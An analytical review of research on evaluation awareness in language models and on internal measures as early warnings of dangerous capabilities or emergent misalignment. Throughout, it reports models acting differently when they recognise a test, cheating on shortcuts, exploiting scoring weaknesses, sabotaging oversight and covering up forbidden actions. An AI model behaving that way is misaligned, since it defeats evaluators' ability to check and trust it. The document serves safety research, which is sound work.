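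The honeypots provide the cleanest evidence because Anthropic measured activations only on the prompts. On the other three misbehaviour tests, it also measured them on the model's responses, so "fake content" activation might have risen just because the model was now writing that the scenario looked fake. However, the honeypots closely resemble scenarios used in training, so the model may have learned to recognise that style of scenario without getting better at recognising tests in general.

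Anthropic suggests that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could probably already recognise tests near the start of post-training and that this recognition later became more salient. It bases this partly on a finding from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. When asked directly, Sonnet 4.5 was not especially good at identifying tests compared with earlier models. This makes it less likely that the model gained a large new ability during post-training, although the institute compared finished models, not checkpoints.

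The study measured how strongly or how often latents were active, but an average over tokens doesn't separate the two. If the average rises from 0.1 to 0.2, the latent may be twice as strong on the same tokens or equally strong on twice as many. Because the SAE was fixed, the study could not show a change in how much capacity the network devotes to a concept.

Among the latents whose activation fell on the misbehaviour tests, the most notable were one for mystical and often harmful AI personas and one for attempts to get round a model's safeguards by describing misaligned AIs. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model's behaviour had really improved. Activations don't have a fixed total, so one latent can rise without any other falling, and the rises and falls together don't show that capacity moved from one concept to another.

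A second method compared outputs instead of activations. The researchers took the difference between the final model's next-token scores and those of an earlier model, added that difference to the final model's scores, and generated text from the result. This exaggerates whatever changed between the two models. The exaggerated model was more likely than the final model to mention being tested, and often did so earlier in its response. The method can reveal rare tendencies, but it measures a difference in behaviour, so it can't locate a representation.

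Claude Sonnet 4.5 doesn't seem to be an isolated case. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, gives two more examples. Claude Opus 4.5 also mentioned tests more often as training went on, and reached a level similar to Sonnet 4.5's despite a different training procedure. In a short training run meant to reduce scheming, researchers filtered out examples that mentioned being tested, but the rate of such mentions still rose. Both examples concern what models write, so neither adds evidence about activations.

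### What happened when Anthropic inhibited the representations

To find out whether these representations affect behaviour, Anthropic steered the final model away from them and from other directions related to tests and fiction. On 100 honeypot prompts, the unaltered model mentioned being tested more than 80% of the time and never misbehaved. Inhibiting any of the directions made it mention tests less often, and inhibiting some of them also made it misbehave, on at most 8–9% of the prompts. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved on about 11% without steering.

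Strong steering of any kind can disrupt a model, so the researchers also tried ten random latents at the same strength. These produced no misbehaviour, so general disruption is an unlikely explanation. A direction might still combine awareness of tests with something about ethics. Anthropic can't rule this out but considers it unlikely, because the prompts and latents behind the directions don't refer to good or bad behaviour.

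The size of the effect depended on the test. Misbehaviour rose from zero to a few percent on research sabotage, compared with more than 40% for Claude Sonnet 4, and stayed at zero on financial crimes. The early checkpoint was more sensitive to the interventions than the final model, and under some of them it misbehaved more on the honeypots than Claude Sonnet 4 did. Anthropic concludes that the model's behaviour improved during training partly because it recognised tests and partly for independent reasons.

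In longer simulated conversations, inhibition mostly made the model go along with harmful instructions, and it did not start pursuing harmful goals of its own. Anthropic suggests a fairly mundane mechanism, in which recognising a test may make the model's ethical principles more salient. No latents for deception or secrecy stood out among those that changed during training, but this is only weak evidence for that explanation.

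The four latents were much less informative about individual responses. Anthropic collected ten responses from the early checkpoint to each of the 100 honeypots, because the final model mentioned tests in too many of its responses. Among responses that did not mention a test, the latents distinguished good behaviour from misbehaviour only a little better than chance. A direction can therefore change a model's behaviour when researchers manipulate it, yet explain little of the normal variation in that behaviour.

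The experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5 measure activation, effect on behaviour and, in this last test, readout. Room is the only one of the four meanings of "how much" that they do not measure.

### Probes and model size

Researchers have studied ease of readout the most, partly because building a probe for an open model takes few resources. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) asked whether larger models distinguish tests from real use more clearly. They built their probes from 203 contrasting prompts, including some that ask a model whether it is aware of being evaluated. The probe at each layer was the difference between the average activations on test prompts and on real-use prompts.

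They then applied the probes to 400 requests from the Situational Awareness Dataset, a benchmark that labels each request as typical of testing or of deployment. They measured the AUROC, the probability that a probe correctly orders a random pair of requests, one of each kind (0.5 for guessing). For each model they took the best layer and recorded how far its AUROC was from 0.5, so 0.3 counts the same as 0.7. This makes sense if the aim is to separate the two kinds, because a probe that ranks them backwards still separates them.

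Chaudhary and colleagues report that this distance follows a power law in model size, from 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters. Under a power law, each doubling in size multiplies the distance by the same factor. That can't continue indefinitely, because AUROC can't exceed 1 and so the distance can't exceed 0.5. They propose using the trend to forecast deceptive behaviour in larger models, which goes well beyond what a probe that detects tests can support.

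The data are also more limited than they appear. The paper refers to 15 models in four families, but names only ten outside the Qwen family. It leaves Qwen out of the main analysis because the Qwen results looked anomalous and because other researchers had found signs that Qwen models had seen some benchmarks in training. The distance did not grow with size in the Qwen models. Leaving out a family that doesn't fit makes a law look more general than it is, even when there is an independent reason to distrust that family.

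Choosing the layer with the highest AUROC adds a smaller problem, because a probe can score well by luck. With 400 requests, a useless probe's AUROC typically differs from 0.5 by about 0.03 by chance, so the best of several dozen useless probes could reach 0.56 or 0.58. Larger models tend to have more layers to choose from, which gives them a slight advantage, but not enough to produce a strong trend. The prompt format also had a substantial effect. For GPT-OSS-20B, the developer's standard chat template gave a much higher AUROC than two alternatives on the same requests.

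### The depth at which awareness is readable

In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) repeated the procedure with more model sizes per family, testing 11 models that included six sizes of Qwen 2.5 and three of Gemma 2. Manek also asked each model directly whether each request came from a test or from deployment. In the table, relative depth is the position of the best layer, where 1 is the last layer.

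| Model | Best AUROC | Relative depth | Accuracy when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 0.711 | 0.33 | 56% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.791 | 0.96 | 49% |
| Qwen 3B | 0.792 | 0.97 | 48% |
| Qwen 7B | 0.690 | 0.56 | 59% |
| Qwen 14B | 0.754 | 0.02 | 62% |
| Qwen 32B | 0.730 | 0.03 | 59% |
| Gemma 2B | 0.756 | 0.89 | 77% |
| Gemma 9B | 0.660 | 0.98 | 61% |
| Gemma 27B | 0.586 | 0.30 | 51% |

Neither family follows a rising power law. As the models grow, Qwen's AUROC rises, falls and partly recovers, while Gemma's falls steadily. The two Llama 3.2 models in the study don't fit a rising power law either, since the smaller one had the highest AUROC of all, 0.873.

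Manek also tested whether the Qwen models had memorised the benchmark. Given the first 60% of a question, they reproduced the rest no better than the other model families did. The benchmark's text was also harder for them to predict than similar questions, whereas memorisation should have made it easier. These tests don't rule out general exposure to writing about AI evaluation, but they weaken the case for excluding Qwen.

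Manek's main finding is that the best probe is near the end of the network in the smaller models, apart from the smallest Qwen, and much earlier in the largest ones. Manek tentatively interprets this to mean that larger models encode the distinction more abstractly, as a property of the whole prompt, and have it available earlier in the network.

For Qwen 14B, a simpler explanation seems more likely. The model has 48 layers, so a relative depth of 0.021 is the first layer. Manek took activations from the input to each layer, and the first layer's input is only the vectors for the individual tokens, which the network has not yet combined. A score averaged over those vectors can depend only on which tokens a request contains. The probe's direction came from the answer token of each contrasting prompt, such as "A" or "B", so at this depth it can't reflect the question either.

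If the layer numbering matches the paper's description, an AUROC of 0.754 at that point shows that vocabulary alone separates the two kinds of request fairly well. The score is therefore weak evidence about whether the model recognises tests. The earlier finding that one standard probe relied on prompt format also suggests that probes can detect surface features of the prompt rather than recognition of a test.

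Probe performance was also a poor predictor of how accurately the models answered when asked, with a correlation between AUROC and accuracy of about −0.09 across all 11 models. The Llama model with the highest AUROC was right in 51% of the answers Manek could interpret, which made up 60% of its total. Neither Manek nor Chaudhary and colleagues intervened on the models, so both studies measured only readout. A higher AUROC in a larger model therefore wouldn't mean that the model devotes more capacity to representing tests.

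### A model trained to mark its own awareness

These studies label a text as a test according to where it came from, but safety researchers need to know whether a model recognised a particular text as a test. The model's own statements are an unreliable guide to this. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites results from the UK AI Security Institute on two versions of Claude Opus. When the institute asked afterwards, version 4.6 identified 45.5% of tests, up from 12.5% for version 4.5. Yet the rate at which the model mentioned being tested without being asked fell from 11.0% to 2.3%.

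To get a label for each prompt, Donnelly and colleagues built a model organism, a model trained to have a property that researchers want to study. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 synthetic documents describing a fictional family of models that add the sign § to an answer whenever they believe they are being tested. Further training taught the model to keep adding the sign but stop discussing tests in its reasoning.

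How often the sign appears depends on what the model is told about its situation. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, it appeared in 5% of answers when the prompt only identified the model as one of the fictional family. Adding a statement that this was an evaluation raised the rate to 94%, and adding a statement that it was not lowered it to zero. Without such statements, whether the sign appeared depended mostly on whether the prompt looked like an exam question. It appeared in nearly all answers to the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, but in only 0.2% of answers in scenarios about misbehaving AI agents, which are the closest to Anthropic's honeypots.

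Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the sign from activations that came before it. They compared ten probes with two newer methods. The Jacobian Lens uses a linear approximation of the rest of the network to see which words an activation makes more likely. The researchers checked for words about evaluation. An activation oracle is a copy of the model with extra training in answering questions about an activation. The table gives the AUC for the best version of each method, measured just before the model began reasoning.

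| Set of prompts | Probe | Jacobian Lens | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real user conversations) | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Triggers | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Median | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.63 |

The medians are well below what a monitor would need, and even they overstate performance because they come from the best of several versions at the most favourable position in the text. The BBH scores are also suspect, because a prompt's first word ("Answer" or "Make") predicted the sign with an AUC of 0.97. On the last two sets, which were designed to study evaluation awareness, the best probe did little better than guessing.

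One reason may be that directions in the model drifted during the extra training. Donnelly and colleagues fitted all three methods to the original Qwen model, so that none could learn what the sign meant, and then applied them to the retrained one. Any drift therefore makes the methods perform worse, as it would a fixed probe.

The direction derived from Hua and colleagues' prompts about real users and AI evaluators did no better than chance as a probe on WildChat, with an AUC of 0.48. Yet steering with it had a large effect. Pushing activations towards "evaluation" raised the rate of the sign on WildChat from 15% to 38%, and pushing the other way lowered it to 1%. The latents in Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the same mismatch between probing and steering. A team that tested its probe only by steering would have had far too much confidence in it as a monitor.

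This study measured readout and effect on behaviour, not room.

### Descriptions of activations in words

Natural language autoencoders replace a sparse autoencoder's list of latents with ordinary text. One model describes an activation in words, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. A more accurate reconstruction indicates that the description captured more of the activation. Researchers don't have to choose which concepts to look for in advance, so a description might mention a suspected test even if no one has built a probe for it.

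Such a description is evidence about readout, but the describing model might pick up from the activation only that the text resembles an exam, and infer the testing on its own. The description also doesn't give an amount. Deleting the words about testing and measuring how much worse the reconstruction becomes would give one, though it would be closer to a variance share than to a capacity.

### The scores for Claude Mythos 5.2

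Developers now report internal measurements of evaluation awareness when they release a model. In June 2026, Anthropic described evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos 5 as significant and not always verbalised, and introduced more detailed ways to measure it. The most recent figures are for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes it as the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2, which has stronger safeguards and is available to everyone.

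The figures come from automated audits, in which one AI system tests another in many simulated situations. An investigator with interpretability tools examines each transcript, and a judge model scores it from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the system card's results for the share of transcripts that scored 6 or higher.

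| Model | Transcripts scoring 6 or higher |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

A score of 1 means the investigator found no sign of awareness. Scores from 2 to 5 cover weak evidence and awareness with no connection to anything the model did. A score of 6 requires internal readouts that link awareness of a test to a concrete choice or action.

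The 43% therefore doesn't measure how often the model recognised a test. Suppose one model recognises the test in 80 transcripts out of 100 and acts on that recognition in 40, while another recognises it in 50 and acts on that recognition in 45. The second model gets the higher figure, even though it recognises tests less often. A rise from one model to the next might reflect more recognition, a closer link between recognition and action, or tools that work better on the newer model.

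The score combines two of the four meanings, readout and effect on behaviour, and doesn't measure room. The investigator judges the effect on behaviour by interpreting the transcript and the readouts, which provides weaker evidence than an intervention would.

cheema makes two criticisms. The first is that the system card leaves it unclear how common evaluation awareness is, because of confusing wording and incomplete results. The second, more serious one is that the card gives little or no estimate of how awareness changes the model's behaviour, in either direction or size. A "concrete choice" might be a refusal to delete evidence that the model would have deleted in real use, or it might be a remark that the scenario looks artificial. Anyone deciding how far to trust the audits would treat the two very differently. cheema contrasts evaluation awareness with evaluation invariance, which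 means behaving the same way whether or not one expects a test. A model that is fully aware and fully invariant would pose no problem for the audits.

In a small behavioural experiment, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gave Claude models a task with a tempting shortcut. In some runs, the prompt began with a sentence explaining that the task was part of a behavioural benchmark. This sentence cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%.

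peralice calls the work very tentative, as it took a couple of days and the comparison uses a single environment. On a separate coding task that was not designed as a trap, Fable 5.2 still exploited weaknesses in the scoring. The benchmark sentence also gives the answer away, so the fall to 7% reflects what the model does once it knows about a test, and not how often it would have worked that out for itself.

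## Whether capacity could warn of a dangerous capability

A model that recognises tests may underperform on them on purpose, so its developers would like a sign of dangerous capabilities that doesn't depend on its answers. One candidate is how much representational capacity the model devotes to the features such a capability would need.

### The argument for an early warning

The budgeting argument implies that training shifts capacity towards the features where it lowers the loss most. If working out how to modify a virus helps a model predict its training text, the features it uses for this should gain capacity. Researchers tracking those features across checkpoints could see this increase even if the model gave poor answers to prompts that looked like tests, because the capacity formula uses only the directions and lengths of the columns.

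In Pythia-6.9B, a probe could tell singular subjects from plural ones before the model chose verbs correctly. The capacity devoted to a concept could plausibly also grow before the related capability appears.

Barez and colleagues argue that behavioural safety methods do not hold up against sophisticated failures such as deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training while pursuing other aims. Their argument is a reason to want a warning sign inside the model. But they also consider it unclear whether current methods for looking inside models are good enough to make up for the weakness of behavioural methods.

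A rise in capacity can warn of a dangerous capability only if three conditions hold, and any of them can fail. The capability must need features of its own, those features must gain capacity before the behaviour appears, and the rise must stand out from the harmless changes that happen during training.

### Knowing about a subject and being able to act on it

Templeton and colleagues found latents for deception but cautioned that knowing about lies is different from being able to lie. They don't think the existence of these latents alone should change anyone's view of how dangerous a model is. They do consider it worth studying when the latents activate.

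A model might devote more capacity to features about pathogens because its training text contained more medical papers or more thrillers. Both the features and the increase would be real, but they would not show that the model could help anyone in a laboratory.

A low share of capacity can also mislead. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models on text from which they had removed documents related to biological threats. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well on these questions when the prompt included the relevant abstract. So a model that devotes little capacity to a subject may still be able to use information about it from a search engine.

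### Storing features and computing with them

A capability usually involves many features, most of them ordinary. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet the prompt "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", which it correctly completes with "Sacramento". They removed each active latent in turn to see how much the answer depended on it. The five with the largest effects were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers.

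None of these latents represents the ability to chain facts together. A model that couldn't yet do so might have all five latents, with just as much capacity devoted to them. How active a latent was on the prompt was also a poor guide to its effect. The Lakers latent was only the 70th most active and the California latent the 97th, and only three of the ten most active latents were among the ten with the largest effects. Templeton and colleagues call the example somewhat cherry-picked, and on some other prompts the method found no interesting intermediate steps.

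Computing with features also takes more space than storing them. Shi and colleagues cite Adler and Shavit, who proved this for certain families of tasks on sparse yes-or-no features. A network of fixed depth that can compute every task in such a family needs more width than a layer that only stores the tasks' outputs.

A layer can represent far more features than it has dimensions. If only one of a million features is ever active at a time, a layer of width 20 can give each feature its own pattern. Twenty numbers, each either +1 or −1, can form 2²⁰ patterns, or about 1.05 million.

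Now suppose the network has to convert each feature into another one, following a list that gives every feature a different partner. The number of possible lists is about 1,000,000 × 999,999 × 999,998 and so on down to 1. Each list needs its own setting of the weights, so the weights must hold at least 18.5 million bits. At 16 bits per weight, that takes about 1.2 million weights, or a square matrix about 1,075 wide. Dividing the weights among four square matrices would lower the width to about 540, still far more than 20. This count applies to a network that must be able to implement any list, so a list with a simple pattern might need much less.

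Feature capacity, Cᵢ, measures only how much of a network's storage goes to each feature. Training could create a dangerous ability without changing any feature's share, much as Chen and colleagues' toy networks learned while every share stayed fixed.

A capability may still create new features, such as intermediate results that later layers use, and these would need capacity. But researchers would have to know which intermediate results to look for before the model had learned to compute them.

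### Persona features

The closest evidence for an early internal warning concerns harmful behaviour rather than a dangerous capability. Betley and co-workers discovered emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to misbehave much more widely. They fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model further on a small dataset) to write insecure code, and it then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions.

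In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced this at OpenAI with insecure code and with bad advice in eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Each dataset had 6,000 examples. They used an SAE with 2.1 million latents on the middle layer to find out what had changed inside the model. They measured each latent's average activation on 44 prompts before and after fine-tuning, and ranked the latents by how much their activation had risen.

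They took 1,000 candidates, mostly from the top of this ranking, and steered the original model with each. Of the ten latents with the strongest effects on misalignment, the most effective was one the researchers call the "toxic persona" latent, which in ordinary text activates on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and subtracting it suppressed misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models. The rise in this latent's activation alone separated all the misaligned models the researchers compared from all the aligned ones.

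The result most relevant to early warning came from training on mixtures of good and bad examples. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. But the toxic persona latent had already become substantially more active at 5%, where the misalignment score was still zero. The latent was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. That model also scored zero on the main misalignment test, although it showed more deception and sabotage of oversight on other tests.

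In the mixing experiment, the latent rose "early" in the sense that it rose at a lower proportion of bad data than the misbehaviour did. The models at 5% and 25% were fine-tuned separately, each on its own mixture, so the experiment doesn't establish that the latent would rise sooner than the misbehaviour within a single training run.

Wang and colleagues also measured activation rather than capacity. They trained the SAE on pretraining text because they expected the important representations to form at that stage. They suggest that the model learns various characters in pretraining and that fine-tuning on bad examples amplifies the misaligned ones. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this account by extracting the relevant directions before any misaligned model exists.

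If that is right, a model can become broadly misaligned by making more use of features it already has, and their capacities might not change at all. The speed of the reversal fits this explanation, since just 35 further training steps on secure code removed almost all the misalignment from the model that had learned to write insecure code. A monitor that tracked only capacity could therefore have missed the clearest known internal warning.

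Wang and colleagues point out that their task was relatively easy. They already knew about the misbehaviour, a model could grade it automatically, and the fine-tuning was short and narrow. When they ranked latents using only the fine-tuning data, without the 44 prompts, the toxic persona latent and three latents for sarcasm were still in the top 100. However, researchers can use steering to identify which of those 100 matter only if they know what misbehaviour to look for. The paper therefore presents an "early warning system" as something still to be built.

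Later work added better controls. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) compares each misaligned model with one fine-tuned on harmless data about the same subject, so that changes due only to the subject cancel out. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* compares its directions with random directions spanning the same number of dimensions. It also criticises earlier work for reporting the similarity between successive checkpoints without a chance baseline.

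### Models trained without the hazardous text

To find out whether capacity tracks a dangerous capability, researchers need models that have the capability and similar models that lack it. O'Brien and colleagues trained both kinds from scratch, each model on 550 billion tokens. The models have 6.9 billion parameters and the same architecture as Pythia-6.9B.

Their strongest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. They made up the difference by repeating some of the remaining text.

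The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on other subjects but knew much less about the hazardous topics. On those topics, their accuracy was close to chance when they scored each possible answer without seeing the others. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, which is good evidence that the knowledge was missing and not just suppressed.

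Models that have undergone circuit breaking are a third kind useful for comparison. This extra training pushes a model's activations on harmful text towards right angles with the original ones. It also lowered scores on the hazardous questions, but fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid the effect. The knowledge was apparently still in the weights, so these models are a rough stand-in for one that could give the answers but doesn't. The comparison is imperfect because circuit breaking deliberately alters the activations from which researchers would estimate capacity, whereas withholding answers might not.

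O'Brien and colleagues offer their models for interpretability research and note that little work has examined the internal difference between deep and shallow ignorance. Anyone using the models to study capacity would have to allow for the filter's breadth, because it removed some harmless biology along with the hazardous material. An unfiltered model might therefore devote more capacity to biology in general.

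Two newer approaches could provide closer comparisons. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) trains protein models of several sizes with several levels of filtering, and measures how much computing it takes to restore the lost capability. A measure of capacity should change step by step across the series. The paper also describes methods that confine hazardous knowledge to a small part of the network during training. Developers can then delete that part to get a second model without the capability. The two models share all their other weights, so fewer unrelated differences would confuse the comparison.

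Filtering may work less well for situational awareness. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it can remove precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not general tendencies such as toxicity. A model recognises a test partly from facts about AI development, which a filter could target, and partly from a general sense of which requests look artificial.

### False alarms and missed changes

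Searching every latent for signs of danger would produce many false alarms. Suppose researchers compare two checkpoints using a dictionary of a million latents, and their test wrongly flags 0.1% of the latents that haven't changed. They should expect about 1,000 false alarms from that comparison. With 32 checkpoints, comparing each with the next would produce about 31,000.

Suppose 20 latents reflect a growing dangerous capability and the test catches 16 of them. Those 16 would be among roughly 1,016 alarms, so only about 1.6% of the alarms would reflect the capability.

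A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more real changes. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a comparison at about 5%, the false alarm rate for each latent would have to fall from one in a thousand to one in 20 million. If the measurement errors follow a normal distribution, this raises the threshold from 3.1 to 5.3 standard deviations. A real rise of 4 standard deviations would pass the first threshold 82% of the time but the second only 9%.

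Choosing the concepts beforehand helps much more. With 50 concepts and the original 0.1% error rate, researchers would expect one false alarm in every 20 comparisons. But they would miss any danger they hadn't thought of.

This arithmetic also assumes that harmless latents stay the same, but a great many of them change during training. An alarm can therefore correctly detect a change that has nothing to do with danger. A feature's share can change because of what happens to other features, as it did in the four-feature example and in Lampinen and colleagues' networks. A stricter threshold doesn't fix this, because the changes are real, not statistical noise.

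Other important changes would set off no alarm, because a feature that already has a whole dimension cannot gain more, however important it becomes.

Researchers could try to sort the alarms by steering with each latent, as Wang and colleagues did to reduce 1,000 candidates to 10. But Wang's team had prompts on which the misaligned models misbehaved. If a model hides a capability, researchers may have no prompts that reveal it.

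### A fair test of the idea

A fair test would fix the concepts, texts, layer, measure and the size of the rise in capacity that counts as a warning in advance, so that researchers couldn't adjust them to get a good result. For each hazardous concept, it would include control concepts that are about as common in the training text and about as hard to recognise. Concepts from virology, for example, might have controls from an equally rare and technical part of geology. Without these controls, a late rise might mean only that the model is slow to learn rare concepts.

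The test would then track these concepts during the training of models with and without the capability. The table shows what a useful measure of capacity would do in four cases based on O'Brien and colleagues' experiments.

| Model | Can answer hazardous questions | Knowledge in the weights | Expected result for a useful measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | Often | Yes | Rises more than the controls |
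| Filtered | Rarely | Little | Rises no more than the controls |
| Unfiltered, with circuit breaking | Rarely | Probably | Stays high |
| Filtered, with a relevant paper in the prompt | Often | Little | Stays low, so it misses this ability |

The third row matters most for safety because it covers the only case where the model's answers show less knowledge than the model contains. If the capacity measure fell along with the benchmark score in this case, it would add nothing to behavioural testing.

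An internal measure can seem to detect a capability early just because the benchmark it is compared with is crude. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on their original set of four-choice questions, which means a model can score well above chance without knowing any biology. So they made a set of 868 questions that are harder to guess. Random guessing would get 25% of these right, give or take about 1.5 percentage points, so a score below about 28% is hard to tell from chance.

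A model could learn a good deal before its benchmark score passed that point. Meanwhile, the probability it gives to the correct answers might rise, and so might its ability to predict unseen text on the subject. Both are easy to measure, so a capacity measure would justify the extra work only if it rose before them as well as before the benchmark score.

One pair of training runs would not be enough, because checkpoints from the same run are closely related. If the internal measure were equally likely to rise before or after the behavioural ones, it would rise first in all of five independent pairs only one time in 32. Training five pairs of 6.9-billion-parameter models would be expensive, so it makes sense to start with smaller models.

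None of the studies described here has all these parts. Wang and colleagues compared different amounts of bad data, but they chose their latents after seeing which models misbehaved, and they measured activation rather than capacity. O'Brien and colleagues built the matched models to test safeguards, not to measure capacity. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes something close to the fair test for fine-tuning. The test would track internal measures and behaviour together as misalignment develops and compare them with matched harmless runs, but the paper leaves this for future work.

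### What developers use internal measurements for

The interpretability teams at two leading developers have moved towards problems where they can check more quickly whether a method helps. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe how their team at Google DeepMind gave up on completely reverse-engineering neural networks. They now choose problems that bear directly on making advanced AI safe, and measure progress with proxy tasks. These tasks have objective results, and success on them should make researchers more confident that they are getting closer to the real goal.

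In the work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, steering against evaluation awareness revealed misbehaviour that the ordinary tests had missed. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) also concludes from this work that simple steering worked better than more complex methods.

Nanda and colleagues spent much of 2024 improving how accurately SAEs reconstruct activations at a given sparsity, but later concluded that they had learned little from those scores about whether SAEs were useful. They learned more from practical tasks. For example, they had predicted that probes built from SAE latents would work better on unfamiliar data, and this turned out to be mostly false. Work on measuring capacity carries the same risk, because researchers could compute precise numbers for years without finding out whether they predict anything. The fair test above would be what Nanda's team calls a proxy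 task.

One commenter on the post objected to the change, arguing that choosing research by its expected impact steers people away from important scientific discoveries, which often come from curiosity.

Anthropic's team described a similar shift a year later in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team had mainly worked towards a full understanding of the mechanisms in neural networks, but it now puts more weight on research that could affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its two main practical aims are to detect misalignment that a model doesn't put into words and to find the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues basic research on how models think and generalise.

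Lindsey gives two reasons that resemble the case for tracking capacity. The first is that a model's written reasoning may become a less reliable guide to what it is doing. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The second is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, so developers need to investigate why.

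Researchers auditing a model look at what is active inside it in a particular situation. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used their method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The descriptions it produced revealed cases where the model internally represented that it was being tested but its output didn't mention this. Lindsey writes that investigations of misbehaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Measuring capacity can't show this, because a feature has the same share of a layer whether or not it is active.
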